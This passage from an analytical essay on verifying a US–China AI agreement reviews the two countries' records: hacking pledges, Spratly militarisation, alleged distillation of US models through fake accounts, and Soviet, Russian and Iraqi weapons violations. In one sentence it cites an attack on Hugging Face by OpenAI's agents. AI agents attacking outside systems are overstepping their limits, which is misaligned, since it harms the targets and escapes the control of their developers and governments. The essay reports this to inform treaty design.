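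The hackers may also have become better at hiding. If FireEye noticed half of all break-ins at first and only a quarter later, a 90% fall in the number it noticed would mean a real fall of 80%. Better hiding could explain the whole decline only if the share FireEye noticed dropped to a tenth of its earlier level, so some of the fall was probably real. However, FireEye's count doesn't show how many of the remaining thefts were commercial.

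The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. In December the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called the campaign a violation of the 2015 promise. China denied it and accused the United States of inventing the facts.

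The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less reason to protect the relationship and the United States had more reason to accuse it. But private security companies also reported that Chinese hacking had returned, so the American case did not rest only on secret intelligence. The most likely explanation is that China restrained its hackers while it thought sanctions were likely, and became less careful when relations worsened. An AI agreement that depended on good relations might fail in the same way.

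At the White House on the same day, Xi also said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* noted at the time that it was unclear what he meant. By the end of 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on the islands, and in 2018 American media reported missiles there. China replied that it had a right to put defensive equipment on its own territory.

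Unlike the promise on hacking, this was a statement of intent by one side, with no agreed definition of militarisation. China could therefore deny a breach without denying what it had built. Satellites quickly revealed the weapons, but this did not make China remove them. A vague promise not to "militarise" AI would be equally easy to evade.

### The accusations of model copying

The most recent dispute about China's conduct concerns AI itself. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale copying of American AI models without permission, through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. The developer doesn't need the original model's code. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that companies often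 distill their own models and that the technique is not illegal in itself.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, from American models since 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through several routes to get access that the American developers had not authorised, and shared premium subscriptions among teams. Anthropic separately reported copying attempts by seven Chinese laboratories and said that such operations can involve fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

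*US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that the agencies also claimed the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weaker than claiming that Beijing ordered or helped the copying. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, mostly against actors in China.

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. It said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to the Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Its defence of distillation in general doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies evaded access controls.

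No treaty forbids this copying. The agencies accused the companies of breaking American developers' terms of use, which are private contracts. Even the 2015 promise would be hard to apply, because it covers theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports, and a government can know about a company's conduct without supporting it. The two sides would also disagree about whether collecting a model's answers is theft.

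The accusations still matter for trust. If they are true, leading Chinese companies hid their identity to get around rules, and the government probably knew and let them continue. Chinese companies have also kept supplying Pakistan's missile programme despite American complaints. Under an AI treaty, Beijing would have to stop its companies from cheating even when the cheating helped China, and these disputes suggest that it might not.

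The evidence is not strong enough to settle this. The claim about the companies' behaviour is better supported, because several American developers can see suspicious accounts on their own systems, although they compete with the accused companies. Outsiders can't check the claim about the government's knowledge. The agencies made their accusations two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, which may have influenced the timing.

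Distillation could also weaken a treaty directly. If the treaty limits only the computing power used for training, a company could stay below the limit and still gain abilities by copying a stronger model. The treaty would need a rule on distillation, or each side would blame the other for exploiting the gap.

### Whether the United States would comply

Beijing raises a similar objection about the United States. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules also bind its own companies. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, asks how Beijing could know that an American laboratory had not continued in secret. If Beijing suspected that one had, she writes, it would have every reason to break the agreement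 too.

China can cite reasons to distrust the United States. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and it has also left the missile and observation treaties it had signed with Russia. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. In 2014, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. The United States regards this as legitimate spying for national security, but a Chinese official may not find that convincing.

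The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that the US government might fail to control American companies even if it wanted to comply with a treaty. Trump has also opposed stronger AI regulation, arguing that it would help China, so the Chinese government could reasonably question whether any American law would enforce a treaty.

Most of this evidence shows open withdrawal, delay or weak control, not covert violation. The United States announced that it was leaving the treaties and reported its delay in destroying chemical weapons. Its press and courts make a large breach harder to hide, although a classified military project could stay hidden from them for years. China has more reason to worry that a later US president would abandon the agreement.

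If Beijing expects the United States to leave the agreement, it may cheat by keeping a secret programme in reserve so that it doesn't start from behind. American planners who expect China to cheat have the same incentive. A longer notice period before withdrawal would reduce this incentive, because each country would have time to restart its work openly.

### What depends on the agreement and what depends on China

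Several of the arguments that China would cheat apply only to particular kinds of agreement. A channel for reporting AI accidents, for example, offers little reward for cheating. China might fail to use it in a crisis, but it would not gain a military lead by staying silent. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that such a system doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first.

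Limits on computing power would be more tempting to break, though inspectors would have something to count. A ban on military uses would have the same weakness as the 2015 promise on hacking, because whether a theft broke that promise depended on the thief's purpose. Negotiators can reduce these problems by limiting things that others can measure and by writing down what counts as a breach.

Any agreement with the present Chinese government would still have other problems. The government can silence people who might expose a violation, it keeps military information secret, and it has often tolerated profitable misconduct by its companies. It also believes runaway AI is far off, which makes it less likely to comply for its own safety, although a serious accident could change that view.

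China's record suggests that it would break an agreement it had come to see as a bad deal if it thought others would not notice or would do little about it. The record doesn't support the stronger claim that China signs agreements in order to cheat. Because China might still break an agreement later, the United States should not rely on its word for limits that matter for military power, and China has reasons not to rely on America's.

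## Soviet and Russian treaty violations

If the United States and China cannot rely on each other's word, it matters a lot how long a great power can hide a violation. The Soviet Union is the past violator most like China, because it was a nuclear power under one-party rule that nobody could force to admit inspectors. It hid the scale of a biological weapons programme for well over a decade, but American satellites found an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk before it was finished. Russia later disguised tests of a banned missile, the 9M729, for several years.

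### Biological weapons under civilian cover

The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975. The treaty had no inspections and let members study dangerous germs only for vaccines and other peaceful or defensive purposes. By 1975 Moscow was already expanding its weapons research. A 1992 memorandum based on the accounts of former participants, published in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), describes how the government moved much of the research into civilian institutes from the early 1970s, under a directorate called Biopreparat, and how scientists used genetic engineering to make germs resist antibiotics.

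The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat also did ordinary medical work, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, so satellite pictures of its institutes revealed little.

The first strong sign came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, where at least 66 people died of anthrax in April and May 1979. In October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident, and early in 1980 it added that an explosion at a military site had released anthrax. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military laboratory, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. The United States already had this evidence, but its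 analysts apparently didn't see what it meant until they knew from the rumours where to look.

The rumours were wrong about the explosion and put the deaths at about a thousand. Even so, by March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents".

### The scientists who believed the false explanation

Soviet officials blamed infected meat. This was plausible because anthrax had long been present among the region's livestock, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring.

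The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In the early 1980s the same intelligence agencies also accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with a poison known as "yellow rain". Investigations, some involving Meselson, did not support that charge.

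In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients and said 79 had the intestinal form of anthrax, which people get from eating infected meat. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

He was right to distrust second-hand reports from agencies that had probably already raised one false alarm. But he gave too much weight to medical data that the accused government had selected while it still refused to let independent scientists into the city. He kept asking to go, and Russia agreed after the Soviet Union collapsed.

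### Matching the victims to the wind

Meselson's team arrived in June 1992. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with relatives, notes that Russian pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

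They worked out where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended a reservists' course at an army base inside the strip, and one man's diary showed that the course began on Monday 2 April. Farther south, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km from the laboratory.

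Researchers used weather records from the city's airport to date the release to 2 April. The wind blew along this line for most of that day, but in fewer than 2% of the readings from the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Infected meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, rather than in a strip that followed the wind. The autopsies also showed damage between the lungs that is typical of inhaled anthrax.

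Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The result proved where the anthrax came from, but not that the laboratory was making weapons. Officers there said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allowed. A vaccine laboratory might leak a tiny quantity, but a release of several kilograms would point to a weapons factory.

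Meselson and colleagues used the death rate to estimate how many spores the laboratory had released. About 2% of the workers in a ceramics workshop 2.8 km downwind had died. If 8,000 spores kill half the people who inhale them, and people vary in susceptibility as widely as monkeys did in experiments, nine spores are enough to kill 2%. For each worker to inhale nine spores at that distance, the laboratory would have had to release about 4 billion, which weigh a few milligrams. Different assumptions about the lethal dose gave a figure 150 times higher, or nearly a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kg. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Nobody has good data on how many people die from very small doses, so the death rate alone could not show whether the laboratory had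 broken the treaty.

### What the defectors knew

Insiders supplied the missing evidence. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He reportedly described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, privately rather than making this public. In January 1991 their experts visited four institutes, where their hosts evaded questions and denied any work on weapons.

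Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that the leak happened because workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter.

Defectors can explain what a building is for and who gave the orders, which satellite images usually don't show. But they may exaggerate, because their value to a new government depends on what they know, and Alibek later sold a book and worked on biological defence. His account is credible mainly because others confirmed important parts of it. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet Union built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Alibek developed a more lethal strain. An American team entered the plant in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent, and found equipment that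 could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

The programme ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected. If it employed 30,000 people throughout, that is one such defection per 450,000 person-years. Few staff could travel abroad, and many knew only their own part of the work. A large workforce therefore doesn't guarantee a leak if the state can stop people from leaving.

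Alibek has also said that he and his colleagues believed the United States had a secret programme of its own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found that the programme had ended. If such visits had started earlier, they might have weakened the Soviet case for cheating.

### A partial admission

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the United States had been right about the treaty violations and the cause of the outbreak. In April he publicly confirmed the Soviet programme and promised Russia would obey the treaty. In an interview that spring he said experts had tried to stop him from learning the truth, and that after the accident the military had moved the laboratories elsewhere.

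The military never accepted this account. In 1998 a general responsible for biological defence said that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines, and that his computer analysis pointed to sabotage meant to discredit the laboratory. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British experts visit its civilian sites, but it never opened the main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

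The U.S. State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and still has such weapons. It points to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad and to a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. Russia denies having biological weapons. The public evidence for a present programme is weaker than the evidence for the Soviet one, since a renovated laboratory might be used for defensive research. But the department has more reason to suspect Russia than China, because Russia's own president admitted that the inherited programme existed, and Russia has never shown that it ended.

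### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Interceptors need guidance from large radars that take years to build, so the negotiators restricted these radars to prevent either side from suddenly deploying a nationwide defence. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they could detect an attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

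Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. An American satellite photographed it in mid-1983.

Moscow said the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. But it closely resembled the Soviet Union's known early-warning radars and was poorly aimed for tracking most satellites. In January 1984 the Reagan administration judged that it was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. Soviet officials in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 they let three American congressmen tour the unfinished building. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and the next month the foreign minister, Eduard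 Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that it was an open violation of the treaty.

The Soviets seem to have acted more out of convenience than to prepare a nationwide defence. Their early-warning network had a gap in the north-east, and building on frozen ground near the Arctic coast would have cost much more. Saving money doesn't excuse the breach. Soviet leaders must have known that satellites would see a building of that size, but they may have expected the claim about spacecraft to protect them, or thought that the United States would do little about it.

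The United States detected the radar a few years after construction began and made a firm finding of a violation less than two years later. The Soviet Union admitted the violation four years after that, when Gorbachev wanted new arms agreements and the United States was refusing to complete a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. The two sides were bargaining over an unfinished radar, which the Soviet Union could dismantle without losing a weapon it already relied on.

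### How Russia disguised the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. A country could also test those missiles on land, as long as it fired them from a fixed launcher used only for testing.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia exploited this exception. Russia first fired the 9M729, a ground-based cruise missile, from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, which looked like a legal test of a missile for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km, which looked like a legal test of a short-range missile. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia was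 also developing similar but legal missiles at the same site, which made the deception easier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States observes the first tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration mentions its concerns to Congress |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the tests with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile, according to press reports |
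| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty |

American intelligence agencies noticed the tests at once but took years to recognise the violation. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that officials "simply did not know until later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the Senate approved in December 2010. The disguised tests can explain most of the delay before 2011, but less of the three years that followed, since the administration was by then worried enough to brief Congress.

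At first Russia claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. The United States had privately given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, but did not name the missile publicly until 29 November 2017. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records that Christopher Ford, then on the National Security Council staff, named it in a speech. Russia then acknowledged that the missile, the 9M729, existed but denied that it could fly 500 km.

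In November 2018 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia had tested the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it flew less than 480 km. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), an independent research website, argued that this was no defence even if Russia had never tested the missile beyond the limit. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, not the distance it had flown in a test. The website also questioned a Pentagon claim that Russia had tested the missile well into the banned range.

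In January 2019 Russia showed the canister of its 9M729 missile to journalists and foreign officers. American and NATO officials stayed away because seeing the canister would not reveal the missile's range. Russia also offered to demonstrate the range if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States rejected the exchange and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729.

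### Counter-charges and the end of the treaty

Besides the launchers in Romania, Russia alleged that two other American systems violated the treaty: armed drones, which it regarded as cruise missiles, and the target rockets used in missile-defence tests. The United States said all three were legal. The objection to the launchers was the most serious, because American ships fire cruise missiles from the same family of launcher, the MK-41. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from an MK-41 on land. The Pentagon said the equipment differed from that in Romania. The test shows that Russia's concern had some technical basis, though it does not prove an earlier breach.

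The case against Russia is stronger, even though the United States never published its flight data. Barack Obama's administration found Russia in violation while it was trying to save the treaty, and Trump's administration repeated the finding. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers agreed in their *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) that the 9M729 missile violated the treaty, although several European governments wanted to preserve it. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had fired 9M729s at it and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the charge, but if its figure is right, Ryabkov's figure of 480 km was false.

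Russia had considered leaving the treaty openly. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to withdraw to counter missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia also proposed opening the treaty to all countries with such missiles, but none joined. The treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, but leaving would have freed the United States to build the same weapons. US intelligence believes that Russia cheated in secret so that the United States would stay bound while Russia armed itself. This motive is inferred, but it fits the sequence of events.

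Exposing the violation did not bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. Obama's government protested, and Trump's began research on a similar American missile and punished companies involved in the Russian one. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of 9M729s. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the violation and China's absence from it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

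### What made a violation hard to find

The evidence that a violation left behind mattered more than the size of the project.

| Violation | First sign abroad | Firm US finding | Admission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | 1979 | 1984, but the scale was unknown until 1989 | 1992, partial | Disputed to this day |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, from about 1980 | 1983 | 1985 | 1989 | Dismantled |
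| 9M729 missile, tested from 2008 | 2008 | 2014 | None | Missile kept, treaty ended |

The biological weapons programme was harder to detect than the radar, even though it had dozens of sites and the radar was one building, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine institute, while a radar's shape and direction reveal its purpose. Without the Sverdlovsk accident, the first strong evidence of the programme might have been Pasechnik's defection, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. The 9M729 missile was harder to detect than the radar but easier than the biological programme. Satellites and other sensors could follow each flight, but analysts had to connect several flights to see that Russia was cheating.

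A firm finding that a state had violated a treaty did not guarantee that the violation would stop. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme, when they wanted better relations with the West. Vladimir Putin did not want better relations enough to give up the 9M729 missile.

### Promises that inspectors could check

Moscow kept some of its largest arms control promises. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991, more than twice as many as the United States. American inspectors visited the declared bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. They also kept a permanent post outside a Soviet missile factory, where they could check any outgoing shipment large enough to contain a banned missile.

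The inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty, so they could not rule out a hidden stock elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a banned missile that the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty and never mentioned in the negotiations. But no one has found evidence of a large secret force of the main Soviet missile, the SS-20.

The INF inspections ended in May 2001, a few years before Russia is thought to have begun work on the 9M729. Continuing them might not have exposed that work, because they were designed to confirm that the old missiles were gone and did not give inspectors access to every design bureau and test.

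Russia also met the limits on long-range weapons in the START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. Both countries completed their reductions in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia later refused to resume inspections interrupted by the pandemic, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States called this a violation, but Russia had announced it openly.

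Russia had other reasons besides inspections to keep these promises. The missile treaties also bound the United States, and both countries wanted to save money on old weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bound both sides too, but Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating and had no inspections to reassure them. Between 1988 and 1991, Gorbachev's government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat continued its secret work on biological weapons. The government's compliance on missiles was therefore poor evidence that it was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention.

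## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the false alarm of 2003

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons under a treaty without inspections. Iraq, by contrast, had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre twice a year. Even so, during the 1980s it built a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly inside that centre. Foreign governments discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying it still had banned weapons, but those weapons no longer existed.

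### What inspectors checked before 1991

IAEA inspectors measured the uranium and plutonium at the plants a country had declared and compared the results with the country's accounts. On routine visits they could go only to agreed points in those plants. These checks could catch a state that took declared material for a bomb, but not one that built separate, secret plants.

The IAEA assumed that a country would need 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium for its first bomb, and it inspected a reactor more often if it held that much. Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but it was split between two reactors at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Fischer argues in his 1997 history of the IAEA that the agency should have counted the two stocks together, which would have meant at least four inspections a year instead of two.

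The agency also had the right to demand a special inspection anywhere in a country if it believed the state was hiding nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War it had never used this right to look for an undeclared site, partly because it did not know where to look. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that governments did not share their intelligence with the IAEA, whose policy was to avoid working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay were among the inspectors who later uncovered the programme.

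### A bomb programme beside the inspected reactors

Iraqi officials told inspectors that they turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. Davis and Kay estimate that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers took part.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Iraq tried several ways to increase the share and made the most progress with calutrons, machines that American scientists had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The process is slow and needs a lot of electricity. The United States stopped using it for weapons after the Second World War and published much of the calutron's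 design.

Iraq tested its calutrons at Tuwaitha, which had more than 80 buildings besides the declared ones. Inspectors had no routine access to these buildings, and a high earth bank hid many of them from view. Iraq then began installing calutrons in a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and built a copy of it at Ash Sharqat. Engineers designed the main hall at Tarmiya for 70 calutrons, and at full capacity the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Eight calutrons were working when the war began in January 1991.

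Foreign intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was buying parts for gas centrifuges, a more modern way to enrich uranium, but expected it to need several years to master them. They overlooked calutrons because the method seemed outdated. Most calutron parts were not subject to export controls. Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. The Tarmiya plant had no visible air defences, and its power line ran underground. Infrared sensors can detect the heat from calutrons, but only a plant operating on a large scale would have stood out.

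The IAEA's audit was correct about what it covered. After the war, inspectors found the declared bomb-grade uranium untouched. Iraq's only misuse of a declared reactor had been to make a few grams of plutonium. The IAEA missed the main programme because nobody had asked it to check whether Iraq's declaration was complete. An AI treaty that let inspectors check only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

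### How the programme came to light

The first clue may have come from Western hostages, some of whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites before releasing them in December 1990. David Albright and Mark Hibbs reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1991 that American officials had found particles on the hostages that suggested the use of calutrons. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, the hostages' clothing carried traces of uranium. Calutrons can leave behind uranium with unusually little uranium-235, but the officials would not tell Albright and Hibbs whether they had found such uranium. The officials did not consider the particles conclusive.

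In spring 1991 an Iraqi electrical engineer defected and described the calutron programme to American officials. He had been living abroad, and when he went back in May 1990 to fetch his family, the government forced him to work on the project. He was right about the calutrons but had no first-hand knowledge of their output. Newspapers still credited him with the claim that Iraq had made 40 kg of highly enriched uranium, which was far too high. Inspectors soon estimated that Iraq could have made 3 kg at most. Iraq later declared only about 600 grams from Tarmiya, enriched to an average of 4%, which is far too low for a bomb.

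Under the ceasefire, Iraq had to let UN inspectors go anywhere. Overhead images in May and June showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large metal discs near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. The discs looked like parts of calutron magnets. On 23 June inspectors photographed crates through the fence of a military base, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another base without warning. Guards again refused to let them in, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the base and photographed the equipment while Iraqis fired shots.

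On 7 July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes but claimed they were peaceful. Eleven days later, the IAEA's board found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any country.

In September, Kay led 45 specialists on surprise searches in Baghdad that produced evidence of a bomb design. On the second day, the team refused to give up documents it had found, and Iraqi forces held it in a car park for four days. Some inspectors read pages to their headquarters over a satellite telephone. The team eventually brought out about 70,000 pages, which showed that Iraq had been working on a nuclear weapon.

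Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN's special commission on Iraq's weapons, estimated that Iraq might have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. In April 1992, weapons designers from four nuclear powers concluded that it was at least three years from its first crude weapon. In either case, the existing safeguards might not have detected the programme in time.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection revealed

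Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had supervised all of Iraq's secret weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, the Iraqi government tried to pre-empt his disclosures by handing over a large collection of documents, which it claimed he had hidden on a farm. It also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war.

The new information included details of a "crash programme" to make a single bomb from the declared reactor fuel. Iraq planned to take the fuel just after an inspection and finish before the next one, six months later. The work was behind schedule when the bombing stopped it in January 1991. The IAEA called the plan a "blatant and readily detectable violation", but inspectors might have detected it only at their next visit. Four visits a year would have cut the delay in detection to three months.

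Baute, who led the IAEA's work on Iraq, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that inspectors already understood most of the nuclear programme before Kamel left. The documents added detail about past work on centrifuges and bomb design, but they did not show that Iraq still had a weapons programme. Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the war. Vice President Dick Cheney omitted this when he cited the defection in August 2002 as a reason to distrust inspections.

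### How the IAEA learned to look for undeclared sites

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told its board in July 1991 that inspectors could find secret nuclear work if they had information about where to look, the right to go there at short notice and the backing of the UN Security Council. The agency obtained much of this over the next six years.

**Environmental sampling** is useful because nuclear work leaves microscopic particles on walls, equipment and clothes, even after cleaning. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to specialised laboratories, which measure the mix of isotopes in individual particles. The method can identify uranium or plutonium in amounts as small as a billionth of a billionth of a gram. If a state has declared only natural uranium and the cloths pick up highly enriched particles, the state has to explain the discrepancy. Sampling later exposed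 false statements by North Korea and Iran. But inspectors have to get close enough to collect the particles, and the particles don't show how much material the state has made. From 1992 the IAEA also sampled Iraq's rivers, lakes and canals for signs of undeclared plants, and by the end of 1996 it had found none.

**Intelligence from member states** helps inspectors decide where to take samples. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images and other information on Iraq, and later on North Korea. Governments had feared that sharing such material would reveal their sources or how much their satellites could see. The IAEA has to allow for mistakes and political motives in what governments choose to share. It can check a tip by visiting the site.

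**The Additional Protocol**, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, gives inspectors wider access in states that adopt it. These states must describe every building on a nuclear site and declare related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit those places and take samples, and they can check other locations if the state's account raises questions. Once at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. Several European governments objected during the negotiations that such access could expose commercial secrets, so the protocol lets a state shield sensitive equipment if inspectors can still do their job.

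Baute writes that with this authority, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, but Tarmiya was not on a declared nuclear site, so inspectors would still have needed a tip or a suspicious purchase to lead them there.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of safeguards where the Additional Protocol applied, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. This record is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under the stronger rules, and a programme that nobody has found would not be counted as a failure.

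### The claims of 2002 and 2003

By December 1998 the IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme and had what it called a coherent picture of the past work. Inspectors left just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said, "The evidence indicates that Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program," as later quoted in the Sun Journal. Three claims became especially prominent.

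Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and most American intelligence agencies thought they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same 81 mm diameter as a rocket Iraq already made. Before 1991 Iraq had acquired special steel and carbon fibre for its centrifuge rotors, so aluminium would have been a step backwards. The IAEA examined the rocket factory and its records and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

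**Uranium from Niger.** Bush said in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The IAEA quickly established that the documents it received about a supposed sale by Niger were forged. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. Britain said it had other evidence of an attempted purchase, and an official British review accepted this in 2004. Whether or not Iraq tried to buy more, it already had hundreds of tonnes of natural uranium under IAEA seal and no working plant to enrich it.

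In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks and railway wagons. He relied mainly on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. American intelligence officers had not been able to question Curveball properly, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made the story up.

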